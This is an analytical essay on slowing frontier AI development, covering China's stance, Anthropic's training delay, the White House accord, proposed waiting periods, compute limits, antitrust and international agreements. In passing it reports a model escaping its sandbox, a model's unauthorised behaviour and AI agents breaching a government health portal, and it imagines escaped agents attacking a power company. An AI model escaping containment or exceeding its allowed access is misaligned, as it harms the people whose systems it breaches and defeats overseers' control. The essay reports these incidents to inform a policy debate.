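China's government has put more public emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure and has already deployed it across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, perhaps years ahead of the West. Ding recommends a similar strategy for the United States. China's approach makes reaching AGI quickly less urgent for it, though a fault in a model that runs ports and power grids could cause great harm.

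Chinese officials also talk about safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence services, has called on the country to speed up work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". "Security" here may include political control as well as protection from accidents. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), China's foreign ministry calls for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all."

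None of these statements gives competition with the United States as a reason for weaker rules at home, so the public evidence that rivalry makes governments less careful is much stronger for the United States than for China. This may partly be because American politicians argue about regulation in front of reporters, while Chinese officials can quietly tell a regulator to go easy on an important company. Chinese leaders still behave as if they were in a serious contest. They have reportedly told the heads of AI companies to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

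### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of September 2026 gave China's government a chance to state its view on pacing AI development. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*). Chinese ministries were also critical. The foreign ministry's spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States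 was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated the essay as American policy, although Amodei runs a private company and was criticising his own government's approach.

Some of the Chinese objections are reasonable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, so it would profit from restrictions on them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is evidence against Ma's claim, but a six-week delay is unlikely to change many minds in Beijing.

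Amodei's two requests fit together from an American point of view. If the United States is a year ahead, it can use some of that year for safety work without falling behind, and chip controls help preserve the lead. From China's point of view, the Americans are asking it to accept second place permanently and help them keep their lead safely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan, if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

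The same Chinese commentary leaves some room for an agreement. The Global Times editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports Chinese experts' view that no winner could escape AI's dangers. A state newspaper may print these warnings mainly to embarrass the United States, but Amodei also gives them, and a government that lets its newspapers print them will find it harder to argue later that Americans invented the danger.

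## Whether agreements or rules can relieve the pressure

Two of the leading developers slowed down in the second half of 2026, although the argument about competition implies that a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, and then delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In November Anthropic announced that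 it had delayed the training of its next model.

Leo Gao's statement that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally was therefore too strong, at least for short stops. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already alarmed customers and regulators, so continuing as before might have harmed the company too. Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a company will let competitors gain on it without a recent incident to prompt the decision.

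### Slowing down alone

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

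The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group uses a computer model of AI progress to compare when AI would reach certain abilities with and without a given policy. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group adds that its estimate is probably a little too low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Staff keep looking for better methods during the six weeks with the help of existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given in that time. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster. Work that takes 42 days without it would have taken 40 days with it, so the six-week delay sets research back by only two days. The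 5% figure is invented for illustration.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay may matter a great deal to a company that wants to sell the best model, yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives. If so, the delay was an inefficient way to slow AI down. It may still have been worthwhile for security, since better protection against theft is useful even if the next model comes almost as soon.

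Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. This wait is shorter than six weeks but has a greater effect because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

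The 14-day wait would also slow research more as research sped up. It would take up about 8% of the time between models if a new one arrived every six months, and nearly half if one arrived every month.

None of this slows Anthropic's rivals. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Gan's modelling gives slightly more reason for hope, since restraint by one of three developers reduced risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

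Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He points out that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Delaying the sale would not have made any model safer, but the criticism has some force, because Anthropic chose the forms of restraint that were easiest on its business.

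### Voluntary agreements

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the option to slow down. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this in turn. In a stag hunt, a developer that would slow down if its rivals did needs this reassurance. But the companies gave up nothing by signing, and sceptics quoted in Scientific American had already suspected that Anthropic's warnings were partly a business strategy.

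The companies made a more definite promise on 29 September, when six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. If the layers work, people who are not responsible for meeting a release date should learn of any dangerous fault.

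The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, since California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly deceiving the public about safety. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, audits alone leave most of the danger in place.

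On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, put forward two principles for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

- Developers should agree on how far it may exceed human ability, and the limit can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.
- A developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

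They suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so a lower score is better. Companies can measure perplexity cheaply, but an agent's danger also depends on its later training, its tools and how long it can keep working. A developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its agents much better at hacking.

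*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that careful developers don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". It has a reason to stress this, because it would get less credit for a pause that didn't set it back. But the lack of any enforcement is odd in a proposal meant to keep careful developers from falling behind, because they would still have no assurance that others were keeping to the limit.

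### Rules with penalties

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. The third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that their compliance could be checked. Anthropic took the first step without waiting for the others, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there.

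His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the steps into five principles for legislation:

| Principle | What it would make visible | What it would make costly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment when a company starts training a model or using it internally | Dangers in models the public has never seen | Hiding a serious incident |
| Compulsory testing by the government or testers it licenses | How a model does on tests its developer did not run | Training or releasing a model that the government judges too dangerous |
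| Embedded evaluators | Whether staff follow the company's stated practices | Cutting corners in private |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | When researchers start using a new model | Using each model at once to build the next |
| Pacing the frontier | Whether safeguards have kept up with capability | Improving capability without improving safety |

The waiting period depends on the evaluators, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not whether the company's researchers began using it after ten days or seventy. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR cannot fine Anthropic. The November proposal partly meets this objection because it would let the government block a release, a training run or a company's internal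 use of a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the result "something close to a license to train".

The waiting period would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build a more capable one, this could happen at most four times a year, however fast the research became. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that made a series of small improvements might never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the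 last one that had completed the waiting period.

The waiting period would delay fewer of AI's benefits than most ways of slowing down, because it restricts only a developer's use of a new model in its own capability research. A hospital could still buy the model on the first day, but the better models that follow would be delayed. By the rough calculation used earlier, in which a permanent catastrophe loses a hundred years of AI's benefits, a two-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Whether it would do that depends on how developers spent the two months.

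Amodei thinks extra time would be much more useful now than in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

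### Capability thresholds or limits on computing power

Amodei had considered two methods for his fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on capability research, or it could block models that pass a threshold of capability without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike.

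Lifland prefers limiting computing power to setting a threshold, which requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks that, with current risk assessment, such judgements will inevitably be contested. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods support this view. If neither the developer nor a friendly outside reviewer can be confident of detecting misalignment, a government agency will probably not do better soon. It would have to approve models it did not understand or block them on suspicion, while a company worth a trillion dollars argued for approval.

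Limits on computing power are cruder than thresholds but easier to check, because inspectors can count chips. The main difficulty would be telling research from ordinary work, since the same chips can do both. Thresholds seem better in principle because they give better incentives, but a rule that people can enforce may be more useful for the next few years.

### Competition law and the leading companies

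If companies tried to make such rules themselves, they could break the law. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices and less choice. If three AI companies agreed to release nothing new for six months, their customers would have to keep paying for the old models, and a court might well treat the companies as a cartel.

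A concern for safety might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, which the society argued would lead to unsafe work. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Agreeing on how to test models probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them. A law that sets the pace avoids most of the problem, because companies are then obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals.

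Critics see this as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, says Amodei wants an exemption from competition law and restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download. Rules often do favour big companies. Inspections that cost $10 million a year are trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion but would ruin a start-up with revenue of $5 million.

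This objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, as parts of California's law do. A waiting period might even help smaller competitors, because it would hold back the company with the most capable model while the rest caught up. The objection is stronger against restrictions on downloadable models, which give customers an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. These models are also the hardest to slow down, because nobody can enforce a 90-day wait on everyone who has a copy of the weights.

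Amodei's position on state law also counts against the suspicion that he wants protection. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

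A government that can stop a training run also gains a great deal of power. It could use that power against a company whose owners had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's model and delay its rival's. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help if courts could review the decisions quickly. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supports independent auditors and shared standards but fears that AI could end up in the hands of a few organisations.

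Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making developers more open and involving more companies and countries. The plan would spread power more widely. Most models of AI races imply that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous, but those models describe competitors who choose their own speed. The extra danger should be much smaller if an enforceable rule sets the speed for everyone.

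None of the five principles was federal law in early December 2026. Goertzel (2026) says in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the White House had opposed Amodei's September essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would still need the president's signature.

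### Agreements between states

Rules in one country can slow AI development only by as much time as that country can safely lose to its rivals. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the American lead over China, and he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

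The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. American rules might provide enough time if the work takes two years, but not if it takes ten. In that case, the choice is between an international agreement and accepting a much larger risk. Nobody knows which estimate is right, which is a reason to start negotiating before the answer is clear. Lifland's proposed first step is risky because China could use the pause to catch up and then refuse to sign anything.

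The United States and China have made a small start. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move in a footnote to his second essay. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick call could explain what had happened and help the Chinese stop the agents.

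The hotline would not slow either country down, and it would work only if the country at fault knew about the incident and was willing to admit it. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). A hotline between governments is of little use if companies do not tell their own government in time. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, called for common measurements and incident-reporting rules, which would at least help both sides agree on what to report.

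Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. The compact could include the two states that matter most, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20.

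Almost any government could sign a promise to keep people in control, because each can decide for itself what control means. Independent checks would be the valuable part of an agreement, but they are also the part states are most likely to object to. An evaluator with an employee's access to a Chinese or American developer would see secrets that the other country's spies would like to have.

A limit on computing power is easier to verify than a waiting period or a capability threshold, so it suits an agreement between rivals better. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but they could not tell from these measurements whether researchers had used a new model before its waiting period ended. A computing limit might still miss progress that comes from better methods rather than more chips. Inspection also has to be fast, because in Fudenberg and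 Koh's model a small improvement in detection can make stopping harder.

### Preparing for rivals who do not slow down

The resilience that Kapoor and his colleagues recommend has a great advantage in a collective action problem because it doesn't need a rival's consent. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from every hostile agent, whether it came from a company that signed the White House Accord, a company that refused, or a criminal who downloaded a model's weights. Preparing also doesn't delay cures or give any government the power to stop a training run.

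Building resilience still takes time, which pacing can provide. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* gives better security around biological laboratories as an example of what people could do while AI development slowed. A government that gained two months through a waiting period but spent nothing on such defences would waste much of that time. Strong defences would also reduce the harm if an agreement failed or a country cheated. They would be least useful against an AI system capable enough to get round them, and the danger of such a system is the main justification for the more drastic proposals for a pause.
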